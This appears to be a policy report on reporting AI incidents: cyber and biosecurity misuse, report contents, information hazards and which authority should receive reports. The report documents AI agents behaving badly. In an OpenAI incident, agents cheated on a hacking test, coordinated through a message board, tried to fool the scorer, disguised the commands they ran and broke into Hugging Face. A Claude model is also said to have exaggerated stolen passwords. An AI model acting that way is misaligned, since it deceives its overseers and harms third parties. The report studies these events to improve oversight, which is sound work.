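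Last, the report should include indicators that other defenders can use, such as the attacker's network addresses, file names and sequence of actions. Addresses soon go out of date because attackers can change them in minutes. Attackers' habits last longer, and developers could describe them in the MITRE ATT&CK terms that CISA already uses. The NCSC says that attacks by agentic frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, so a good description of the noise is valuable. The agency also warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

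A developer won't have all this information on the first day. Healey argues that governments should first identify the decisions a report needs to inform, then set the deadline and questions to suit them. An authority needs the access route, known targets, indicators and a contact early so that it can warn victims and other defenders. The model version, failed safeguards and degree of autonomy can wait for a fuller report, because the authority needs them to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

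Proposals differ on how soon developers should send the first notice. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require them to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that deadlines which assume a finished root cause analysis produce unreliable reports. That is a good reason not to demand every detail at once, but a weak argument against a short first notice that accepts "not yet known" as an answer. Twenty-four hours makes sense for an attack that is still under way. For an intrusion that ended months ago, the 72 hours in the earlier sample clauses would be enough.

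The Frontier Model Forum also points out that receiving reports doesn't give an authority the capacity to respond to them. A 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't help if a notice sent on Friday evening goes unread until Monday.

### A sample report

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude to break into organisations. The table puts that account into the form described above. The last column lists what Anthropic did not disclose publicly, though the company may have told the authorities more.

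| Field | Public account | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of event | Attack by people using the model | |
| Dates | Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, mapped the campaign over about ten days and published its account on November 13 | When the campaign began |
| Model and version | Claude, through the programming tool Claude Code | The version |
| Access route | Accounts that Anthropic banned as it identified them | How many accounts, and how the attackers obtained them |
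| Source of instructions | A group that Anthropic judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state | Most of the evidence for that judgment |
| Degree of autonomy | The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack | How Anthropic arrived at the percentage |
| Targets | About 30, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies; a small number of the attacks succeeded | The names and the exact number of successful attacks |
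| Safeguards that failed | The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and posed as a security firm testing its defences | Which filters or monitors missed this, and for how long |
| Warning to victims | Anthropic said it notified affected organisations "as appropriate" | When, and how many |
| Indicators for defenders | None | Network addresses, file names and similar traces |

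The account was unusually detailed for a company with no clear duty to publish one, and it gave other developers a pattern to look for. It would be much less useful to a hospital's security team, because it lacked the indicators the team would need to search its own logs for the same attackers and the dates that would show how far back to look.

Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The developer's logs would therefore have contained claims of break-ins that never happened, so the entry on targets needs confirmation from the victims.

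The autonomy figure doesn't show which decisions people made. If they made only four to six in each attack, the model may well have done 90% of the work, but people could still have decided whether to break in and what to steal. Lawyers could disagree about whether a few approvals amid thousands of automated requests amount to meaningful human oversight. A list of the decisions would be better evidence on that question than a percentage.

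If a 72-hour deadline had applied from mid-September, an authority would have received an initial notice almost two months before the public did. Most of the entries in the last column could have followed soon afterwards in a confidential report. Anthropic had good reasons not to publish some of them, especially the victims' names.

### Whether reports would help attackers

A report with all these fields could also help future attackers. It might contain the exact wording that got past a filter, an unrepaired flaw, or the name of a company whose network is still open. The original attackers can use even a list of indicators to learn what the developer can see and what they need to change.

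How much a report could help attackers depends on the kind of attack. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent wave of attacks are new and that the tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, so criminals would learn very little from a report on one of those attacks. A report that included a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards would be more dangerous, because anyone with an account could copy the prompt the same day.

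Developers can usually describe a failure without including the details needed to repeat it. If a report says "The filter assessed each request separately and missed an attack divided into twelve requests," an official knows what to ask about. The developer can keep the twelve requests themselves until an investigator needs to reproduce the failure. Similarly, an authority needs the victims' names, but a public summary can give just their sector and country.

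Indicators need to circulate faster and more widely than the rest of the report. Developers already share some under their voluntary agreement, which lets recipients use them only for safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection. The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the exchange, says it has led to concrete improvements but gives no examples. So far only six AI companies take part, which leaves out most of the organisations that attackers break into.

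An authority could pass on indicators without revealing how the developer's safeguards failed. CISA can already protect some voluntary reports from public disclosure. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that American infrastructure operators also want Congress to grant a ten-year renewal of the law that supports this kind of exchange between companies and government.

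Some delay is reasonable. A developer might need a day to close all of an attacker's accounts before anyone circulates the addresses, because a leaked warning would let the attacker move to accounts the developer hadn't found. But a developer that waits for a complete repair may wait for months, and some weaknesses in models have no complete repair. The authority should therefore consult the developer and then set the date for sharing indicators, while keeping the details of an unrepaired safeguard confidential for longer.

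## What a biosecurity incident report should capture

A rule that requires reports only after harm has occurred would produce a biosecurity report only after an outbreak had begun, and perhaps not even then. A ransomware victim knows about the attack as soon as its files stop opening, but a person who catches a deliberately altered virus may feel well for days, and the first doctors may mistake the illness for flu. To file a report, the developer would need reason to think that somebody had caused the outbreak and that its model had helped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates in nature would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. There may be even less evidence of the model's role, because a user can spread questions across several companies' models, and some services keep no record of conversations.

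Reports about biology therefore have to rest on earlier signs. A lawmaker could choose from five:

- a developer finds that its model can give meaningful help towards a biological weapon;
- somebody defeats a safeguard in a way that works repeatedly;
- a developer closes an account because it suspects weapons intent;
- somebody steals a model that has dangerous biological abilities;
- a DNA supplier receives a suspicious order from a customer who used AI to prepare it.

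All five can occur when nobody is building a weapon, so a drafter needs to know roughly how often each would be a false alarm. There is little public evidence on this.

### What developers have disclosed

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had yet published evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. It then described five possible cases on its own platform, most from May 2026. In all five, people had bypassed its restrictions on where customers may use Claude.

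| Research | How the user reached Claude | What the biological filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | A reseller platform that served dozens of researchers | Blocked the requests |
| Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals | An American server and an anonymous email address | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
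| A grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus, which Claude drafted in about an hour | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Let the requests through |
| Designing compounds based on animal venoms | From an unsupported region, by a route Anthropic did not disclose | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | From an unsupported region, by a route Anthropic did not disclose | Let most of the work through |

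Anthropic banned the accounts, and in the first case it also told government authorities and other AI companies. It doesn't claim that any of the researchers intended harm. All of the research was dual-use, meaning it could lead to a medicine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

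Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's cases comes from journalists. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from July, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. Experts who reviewed the exchanges thought some answers could have helped with a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities, and no US law required it to. It is unclear whether the users meant harm or were testing the chatbot.

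OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. It also gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many of the referrals concerned biology.

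OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which also draws on the *Journal*. At that rate, 200 referrals would have taken more than six years. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's account without telling the police, who allege that she killed eight people in a Canadian town about eight months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). A company has good reason to refer more users after a case like that, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users have become more dangerous. OpenAI could include a breakdown in its first Community Safety Report, due in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

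### False alarms

#### A model that could help

Anthropic says its 2025 models were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. If other developers are in the same position, nearly every new frontier model will require a capability report. Some of those models will do well on test questions but be of little use in a laboratory.

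A capability report is therefore more useful as a record of the evidence than as an alarm. Under the earlier sample trigger clause, a developer would file one once it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a biological threshold. It should file again if its assessment changes. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its future models would carry a higher risk of helping with bioweapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer, then lowered the rating in the autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. A developer should give the authority its reasons for a change like that.

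#### A safeguard that fails repeatedly

CybersecAsia reports that researchers have found persistent users can get past the filters of major chatbots in about five turns of conversation. If developers had to report every bypass, officials would receive many reports about answers that were vague, wrong or available in textbooks.

Two conditions would remove most of these. The method would have to work in a set share of fresh attempts, say five out of 20, and a qualified biologist would have to confirm that the answers contained what the safeguard was meant to block. It shouldn't matter who found the method, because if a developer's own testers discover one that works on a released model, a user could too.

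#### An account closed on suspicion

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag innocent people, because innocent users far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a million people ask a model about biology in one month and ten of them want to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would flag about 1,009 people, fewer than 1% of them dangerous. If human reviewers then cleared 95% of the innocent users and kept eight of the nine dangerous ones, 58 people would remain flagged, 50 of them innocent.

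OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) likewise says that automated systems may pick up worrying signals without fully capturing intent, so staff review the context. The duty to report should therefore depend on a reviewer's conclusion, not a filter's alert. That would keep the number of reports manageable. Even if the "hundreds" of ChatGPT users meant 900 in a year, an authority would receive about 17 reports a week from OpenAI.

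The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies should generally share near misses and false positives through voluntary channels. That makes sense for ordinary alerts, but not for accounts a reviewer has closed on suspicion of weapons intent, because OpenAI closed such accounts without telling the authorities.

The trigger should also cover worrying accounts that a company may close for some other reason. Anthropic banned the users in its venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on location, so a trigger limited to "accounts closed for weapons intent" would not have covered those cases. The sample trigger clause earlier in this report doesn't clearly cover them. A drafter could add "any account whose user a qualified reviewer reasonably suspects of trying to make a biological weapon, whatever reason the developer gives for closing it".

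Closing a user's account may not stop their work. The operator of the platform in Anthropic's first case regained access within days, then changed its software to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Those companies might have had nothing to report, because nobody had defeated their safeguards. The first developer should therefore update its report when a banned user returns, and the authority should warn the other developers.

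#### A stolen model

When a model is stolen, the developer is usually more certain of the theft than of the thieves' motives. Most thieves would probably want money or a competitor's technology, but the developer can't know who will end up with a copy. The biological part of the report can be short, covering the highest biological threshold the model had reached and which safeguards would still work on the stolen copy.

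A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the conversations used to train it contain little about those subjects. It also says that the original model's safeguards don't transfer. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba.

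A reporting trigger limited to stolen weights would miss such a campaign, but one that covered all distillation would include a common and legitimate training method. Drafters could limit the trigger to large-scale, unauthorised copying of a model that had reached a biological threshold.

#### A suspicious DNA order

Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the risk to the combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Different companies usually control these, so each sees only part of what a customer is doing. In a 2023 demonstration for the White House, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a dangerous pathogen, then put the unassembled components in test tubes and had a colleague take them to a meeting, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. In a real plot, the AI developer might see only the questions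 and a supplier only the order.

Laboratories regularly order genetic material from dangerous organisms to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests. As more biologists use AI, a customer's use of it will be weak evidence of what they intend. It would be more useful to know that a DNA supplier and an AI developer had independently become suspicious of the same person, but an authority could discover this only if it received reports from both.

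None of Anthropic's five accounts mentions a DNA order, but this is weak evidence about how often such orders occur, because developers seldom know what their users buy. Officials also can't rely on suppliers to notice every such order. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have asked the US Congress to require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

### What pathogen laboratories already report

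US laboratories already report biological incidents before anyone falls ill. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees work with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who has a listed pathogen or toxin must immediately report its theft, loss (being unable to account for it) or release, such as a needlestick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* uses this programme as one of the models for its proposal.

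In 2024, the programme received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases. Laboratories provided health services, such as symptom monitoring or antibiotics, to 945 people after the releases, and none of the releases caused illness. The FBI was told of all nine losses. Eight turned out to be record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the laboratory recovered the material. If the law had required reports only when somebody fell ill, the programme would have received no reports in 2024 instead of 282.

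A rising count is also hard to interpret, because laboratories may have become more careless or better at reporting. HHS, the US health department, counted 83 reports from February 2003 to the end of 2006. *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States* (Henkel, Miller and Weyant, 2012) counts 727 between 2004 and 2010. If the two totals are comparable, the number rose from about 20 a year to at least 160 a year after 2006. For 2018, HHS's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022) lists eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts.

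The programme also helps oversee dual-use research. Laboratories need its approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. In 2024, it received two requests for such experiments and approved both. These figures cover only a small part of dual-use research, so they are weak evidence of how well oversight works more widely.

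Prior approval works best when officials can list the dangerous materials and experiments in advance. The virus in Anthropic's first case isn't on the programme's 2024 list, and none of the programme's three categories of restricted experiments is based on how easily a virus spreads. An AI law that relied on a fixed list of topics would have similar gaps.

An AI law could still follow the programme by using equally plain definitions, requiring developers to report a theft even if they later recover the stolen copy, and requiring a named person to sign the report. An early version of CDC and APHIS's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* had to come from a laboratory's "Responsible Official".

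More than two-thirds of the 2024 release reports came from laboratories that weren't registered with the programme. These can include hospital laboratories that find a listed pathogen in a patient's sample. An equivalent rule for AI would require cloud companies and resellers to report as well as developers, since two of Anthropic's five cases involved resellers.

Other features don't transfer. A laboratory can detect a theft by counting its vials, but a thief who steals model weights takes a copy, so the developer still has the original. At the end of 2024, only 8,902 people had the programme's approval to handle listed materials, after FBI checks, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users whom its developer can't identify. The closest equivalent to this approval is a trusted-user programme, in which a developer checks people before giving them access to its models' strongest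 biological abilities. Anthropic now considers this the only safe way to offer them. It would also reduce false alarms, because reviewers would know who was asking and why.

### What to restrict and what to publish

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Like a cyber report, a biological report can reveal the method that defeated a safeguard, but it may also contain scientific details of what the user was trying to do. It can also harm innocent people by naming them. Engadget's headline said that Anthropic had "caught" scientists furthering biological weapon research, although Anthropic hadn't established that any of them intended to. If the company had named them, their careers and perhaps their safety could have been at risk.

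Anthropic says it withheld the institutions, countries, techniques and specific biological agents, but it named the virus or virus family in its first three cases. Companies evidently need clearer rules on how much to publish. A law could put the sensitive details in a restricted annex and give each reader only the parts they need for their work.

| Reader | Needs | Doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Police and security services | The user's identity and location, any known purchases, and the reasons for suspicion | The method that defeated the safeguard |
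| Other developers | Enough about the method to test their own models | The scientific details, or the user's name unless that person may be using their models |
| DNA suppliers | The customer's name and the kind of order to look for | The conversation |
| Public health officials | The pathogen or toxin, the place and the likely timing | The method that defeated the safeguard |
| The authority's assessors | The whole annex and, if necessary, a look at the conversation | A permanent copy of the conversation |

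The assessors would need full security clearance, and there should be only a few of them, including biologists who can judge how much the model helped. Police officers and health officials could work from extracts under their usual confidentiality rules.

Reviewers at the developer also read dangerous conversations, often before any official does. A lighter check might be enough for them. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, relies on an FBI search of electronic records that is valid for three years. The program refused access to 18 people in 2024 based on these searches.

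Numbers are usually safe to publish, but they need some explanation. US law requires an annual account of the "number and nature" of reports about dangerous pathogens, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). The nature matters because nine missing pathogens would sound alarming to anyone who didn't know that eight were record-keeping problems. An AI authority could publish the number of reports for each of the five signs, how many it later found to be false alarms and how many it passed to the police. It should combine developers' figures and publish them annually, because there are so few frontier developers that a table showing one theft in March could identify the company.

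### A sample report in two parts

In this hypothetical case, somebody repeatedly gets past a released model's biological safeguard in early 2027. The developer files both parts of the incident report together. The authority checks the open part for sensitive details and publishes it once the developer has repaired the safeguard, or after 90 days if the repair takes longer.

| Open part | Entry |
|---|---|
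| Type of event | Safeguard defeated repeatedly; account closed on suspicion of weapons intent |
| Period | First quarter of 2027 |
| Model | A released frontier model that had reached its developer's lower biological threshold |
| Known harm | None |
| Discovery | A member of staff reviewed a flagged conversation nine days after the first successful attempt |
| Safeguards | The filter on users' requests failed; the account review worked |
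| User's intent | Not established |
| Response | The developer closed the account, informed the authority and began repairing the filter |
| Outcome | Under investigation |

The restricted part has the details that officials need in order to act. The entries below describe sensitive information without including it.

| Restricted part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible official | Name, signature and a telephone number that somebody answers at any hour |
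| Model | Exact version, and the products that use it |
| User | Name, payment details, network addresses and linked accounts, as far as the developer knows them |
| Subject | The name of the pathogen or toxin and the stage of the work, with no methods |
| Help the model gave | One biologist judged it greater than an ordinary web search would give; a second thought it about the same |
| How the safeguard failed | The filter missed requests that the user had put in an unusual form. Testers repeated this in 13 of 20 new attempts. Assessors can see the exact wording at the developer's office |
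| Reasons for suspicion | The user asked how to hide the purpose of the work |
| Reasons for doubt | The user's email address belongs to a university, and many of the questions fit vaccine research |
| Purchases | None known, but the developer can't see the user's orders |
| Requests to the authority | Ask DNA suppliers about recent orders, and warn a second developer whose model the user mentioned |
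| Access to this part | Four assessors; the police receive only the entries on the user, the reasons for suspicion and doubt, and purchases |

The report should include the two biologists' disagreement, because officials might otherwise treat one person's judgment as settled. It is just as important to include the reasons for doubt. If the university confirms that the user is developing a vaccine, the authority should record a false alarm, ask everyone who received the user's name to delete it, and tell the developer so that it can reconsider the ban. The developer would still have to repair the filter, because the same method would work for someone who did want a weapon.

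## Receiving, protecting and investigating reports

The developer in that example asked the authority to check recent DNA orders and warn another company. Neither request helps if nobody reads the report. Officials who receive a report have to judge how urgent it is, store it safely, warn people at risk, find out what went wrong, make sure the developer fixes it, and tell other developers what to look for. Any of these steps can fail for weeks before anybody notices, so an authority also needs to know the signs of failure.

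### From arrival to lessons

A developer's own description of an incident can mislead the people who triage reports by urgency, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did. A duty officer should ask whether the attacker or agent is still active, whether anyone could be hurt, and who else is exposed. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up severity scoring before an incident, but officials shouldn't rely on the developer's own score. It is better to measure how long a report waits before anyone reads it and how long it takes to reach the officials responsible for AI. In the Medicare case, the report waited almost 36 hours to be read and took nine days to reach those officials.

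Access to reports should be limited, but someone on duty must always be able to open them in an emergency, such as an attack on a hospital. An authority can let any duty officer open contact details and containment advice while restricting access to dangerous methods, as with the biological annex. It should also log everyone who opens a report. An unexplained log entry, or a call from a journalist who has a copy, would suggest a leak. A practice alert on a Sunday night would show whether the people on duty can open what they need.

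Warnings can fail because the developer and the authority each assume that the other has told the victims. The October federal guidance only advises developers to coordinate with victims, and Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One named official should keep the list of victims, record when each was warned and follow up with anyone who hasn't replied.

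First accounts are often wrong. OpenAI updated its public account of the Hugging Face breach, adding that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure only if a company makes them silently, because a dated correction preserves a record of what the company knew and when. An authority should keep every version of a report for the same reason. If it overwrites the first version, it can't later judge whether the developer was slow, mistaken or evasive.

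Officials can easily neglect the last step, sharing lessons, because no victim is waiting for it. The neglect becomes apparent when a second company has the same accident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR said in July that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that it had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

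Lessons from an incident can be useful without revealing anything dangerous. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into a series of programs. In a forum discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a reader cites the report's estimate that 30–40% of those programs can't be broken in the intended way, and adds that impossible tasks are well known to make agents cheat. Any other company using ExploitGym could check for impossible tasks the same day.

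### Where reports should go

| Recipient | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | Can demand documents and penalise silence | Developers may let their lawyers write the reports |
| A testing institute, such as AISI | Its staff understand the models | AISI has no power to demand anything, and may have tested the model itself |
| A cyber agency, such as Britain's NCSC | Knows how to warn victims and handle secret material | Has less expertise in biology, and may treat an escaped agent as an ordinary break-in |
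| An emergency office, as in California | Can reach police, hospitals and utilities quickly | May have nobody who can assess a root cause analysis |
| A single desk that routes reports | Gives developers one contact for every kind of incident | Adds a handover at which officials can lose track of a report |

It is probably best to send all reports to a single desk, provided it stays responsible for each one until another body accepts it in writing. Otherwise a report about a toxin could pass from the cyber agency to the health department to the police, with each expecting another to act. The desk can be small, since few companies train frontier models, and an emergency office or a cyber agency could take its reports at night. The statute should name the desk as the legal recipient, so that a developer can't claim to have met its deadline by writing to another government office.

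The desk should accept reports from outsiders too, because victims and researchers discovered some of the 2026 incidents before the developers disclosed them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. It found that voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared.

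### Whether testers should also enforce

*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute and academics, argues that Britain's AISI should become an independent statutory body but not a regulator. The paper says that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and that the power to punish them would put that trust at risk. AISI would monitor whether companies comply and publish what it finds, and existing regulators would enforce the rules. Until Parliament decided which regulators would do this, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against politicising the decisions.

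Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. Companies would prefer a tester that can't fine them, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A weakness of the argument is that if a minister can fine a company on AISI's evidence, the company's lawyers will treat a conversation with AISI as the first stage of enforcement, whatever the statute calls it.

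The main argument for combining the two jobs is that few people can tell a badly designed test from a dangerous model, so splitting the jobs between two bodies may leave the enforcer without any of those people. As of 2024, the British government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to build existing regulators' abilities in AI. A combined body would also avoid a handover during an emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, both investigates accidents and changes the safety rules.

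On the other hand, a combined body might have to investigate its own mistakes. If AISI tested a model and found no serious problem, and the model then helped someone attack a water company, the investigators would have to ask whether AISI's test was good enough.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is less satisfied with voluntary cooperation. In its November report, it warns that this doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments differ. The gaps it lists include the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models and of a power to halt their deployment. But the committee also wants to protect the cooperation AISI relies on, and it doesn't say in its summary which body should hold the new powers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position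 as calls for regulation grow.

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to see models and logs without giving it the power to fine anyone. That would address the committee's concern about access and keep most of what the Tony Blair Institute wants to protect. A regulator would decide on penalties, using its own specialists to check AISI's evidence.

Any body that tests or investigates needs protection from political pressure. The US testing centre, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Without published results, outsiders can't easily rule out interference with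 the centre's tests, though informal reporting doesn't prove that any has occurred.

### The White House's reporting process

As late as September 2026, the Trump administration's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House planned to keep the framework private, and the few company representatives who had seen it were relying largely on memory.

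That changed in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that every AI company must disclose and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

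Days later, the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It made Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, responsible for the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began with that meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

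The process was still unsettled at the end of November. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force was discussing how developers and operators of critical infrastructure should share information, while AI companies were developing their own systems for disclosing unexpected agent behaviour. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

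Developers are currently under an order to report but have no settled procedure for doing so. Hoefer notes that the October guidance provides channels for sharing information with NIST, NSA and CISA, so a company could have four federal contacts unless Michael's process combines them. A defence official may be well placed to respond to an attack by a foreign state, but it is less clear that his department should handle a false tip to the Philadelphia police or investigate a developer that is also one of its suppliers.

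### A 2025 proposal for a national-security regime

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Alejandro Ortega of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out a fuller design, in which a single government agency would receive reports, investigate them and make rules.

| Phase | What the developer does | What the agency does | Powers the agency needs |
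|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | Writes a "national security case" before releasing a model, and treats any event that weakens a claim in it as an incident | Checks that the case covers the main dangers | To demand the case, and possibly to review it before release |
| Rapid response | Reports within 24 hours, through a contact point staffed at all hours | Coordinates containment with companies and other agencies | To receive reports, share details and use existing emergency powers |
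| Hardening defences | Gives investigators access and changes its safeguards | Finds the root cause and decides what must change | To obtain logs, documents and access to the model, and to issue binding orders to all relevant developers |

A national security case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A developer might claim, for example, that its model can't help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise attack part of the electricity grid. If the developer then finds such a person using the model to attack the grid, the claim is false and the event is reportable, even if the attack causes no outage. Staff can decide whether to report an event faster by checking it against claims written in advance than by judging whether it "could plausibly" cause serious harm, which is the OECD's test for a hazard.

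Ortega describes a scenario in which an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. Six hours after discovering this, the developer calls the agency's emergency line. The agency warns the grid's operators and passes the attacker's network addresses to the police. Twenty days later, with the danger over, the agency starts a root cause analysis, using a complete log of the attacker's prompts and the model's responses. It finds a new trick that got past the filter. It then orders developers to amend their cases if they had overlooked such emails, and requires companies to test future models against similar tricks.

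The proposal's definition of an incident is its best feature, because it ties each report to something the developer promised. It also gives developers a reason to promise little, as Ortega acknowledges. He suggests that the agency review each developer's case and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. More seriously, the regime covers only publicly released models, so it would have excluded the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. Ortega says that developers could in principle also write such cases for models used internally. He leaves for later work how to treat open-weight models and whether an agency would have the technical skill required.

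### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

No agency with such powers investigated the Hugging Face breach. Instead, OpenAI let in Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data was too limited.

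Greenblatt (2026) summarises the inquiry in a post with the same title. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their unedited written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The transcripts showed how the attack had grown out of cheating:

- On July 8, one agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there.
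- Within four hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its answers, which let them cheat on any task.
- They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they looked for ways to make the cheats seem genuine. Some deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked.
- One agent found credentials for Hugging Face and later designed a malicious upload that made its server hand over unrelated files. Hundreds of others were using the method within hours.

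About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to get the answers, as the first accounts had said. Better protection for an answer key therefore wouldn't have removed the main motive.

In at least 96 of the transcripts behind these findings, more than 7%, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The examples the team saw were obvious trials, and it found no case of an agent altering the original transcripts. The team also saw little sign that agents wanted to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Its conclusions about the agents' reasons therefore seem fairly reliable for the week it studied.

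A bigger worry is that the investigators, with so little time, relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had produced roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense, according to readers who quote the full report. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the model had understated the deception on purpose. Still, an official inquiry should have the money to use another company's model for this work.

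### What the outsiders could not see

The agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It left out how far the intrusion had spread and whether the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. The scope also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

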